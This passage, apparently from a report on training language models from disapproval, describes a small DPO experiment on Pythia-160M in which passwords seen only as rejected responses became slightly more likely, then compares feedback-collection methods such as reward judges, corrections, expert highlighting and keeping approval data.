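A model trained without demonstrations can still learn something dangerous from text that training only penalises. In a 2023 experiment, a researcher created 2,560 passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26. The researcher used DPO to train Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with the passwords always as rejected responses. The researcher then taught the model to write 95% of the passwords after a special prefix, and checked whether the prefix also made the other 5% more likely.

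The prefix made the remaining passwords slightly more likely, though the model had seen them only as text to avoid. The model gave each correct token a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance. A whole password was about seven times as likely as under random guessing, but still practically impossible to produce.

The effect also appeared only in some models, and it depended on the special prefix and on freezing half the network. It held only when less than a quarter of the passwords were left out of the final training stage, and the 13% comes from the most favourable point in that stage. The experiment therefore shows that such leaks are possible, but not that they are a practical danger. The risk should be smallest when a model trains on its own bad answers, since it already knew enough to write them. A developer who penalised hazardous answers from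 a stronger model could be adding knowledge that the weaker model didn't have.

### Choosing a method

A reward like OpenAI's fits best when a domain has only disapproval because good answers are dangerous. Judges can score how useful a safe alternative is without anyone writing the hazardous version. In cybersecurity, the developer could add refusals that give a specific reason and leave out the stock refusal sentence. Adding these reduced false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments.

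If judges can recognise a bad answer but can't write a good one, a stronger model can write corrections for them to accept or reject. Their approvals then identify answers worth imitating. This won't work for questions that are beyond both the judges and the correcting model. Those need a demonstration from someone who knows the answer, or a response of "I don't know".

When expert time is short, Ye and Benton's proxy seems a good fit, as long as the experts write comments instead of giving only scores. A hospital that can't collect thousands of comments could have its pharmacists highlight the faulty sentence, since even that small hint helped in mathematics. Highlighting, like a thumbs-down, might also suit doctors who worry about liability, though no experiment described here tested this.

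Sometimes the missing information exists, but the developer has discarded approvals or hasn't recorded which answers people read without complaining. Keeping that data would be cheaper than any of these methods. The Nairobi clinicians approved most of the answers they rated, so a developer who kept those ratings would already have thousands of examples of acceptable answers.
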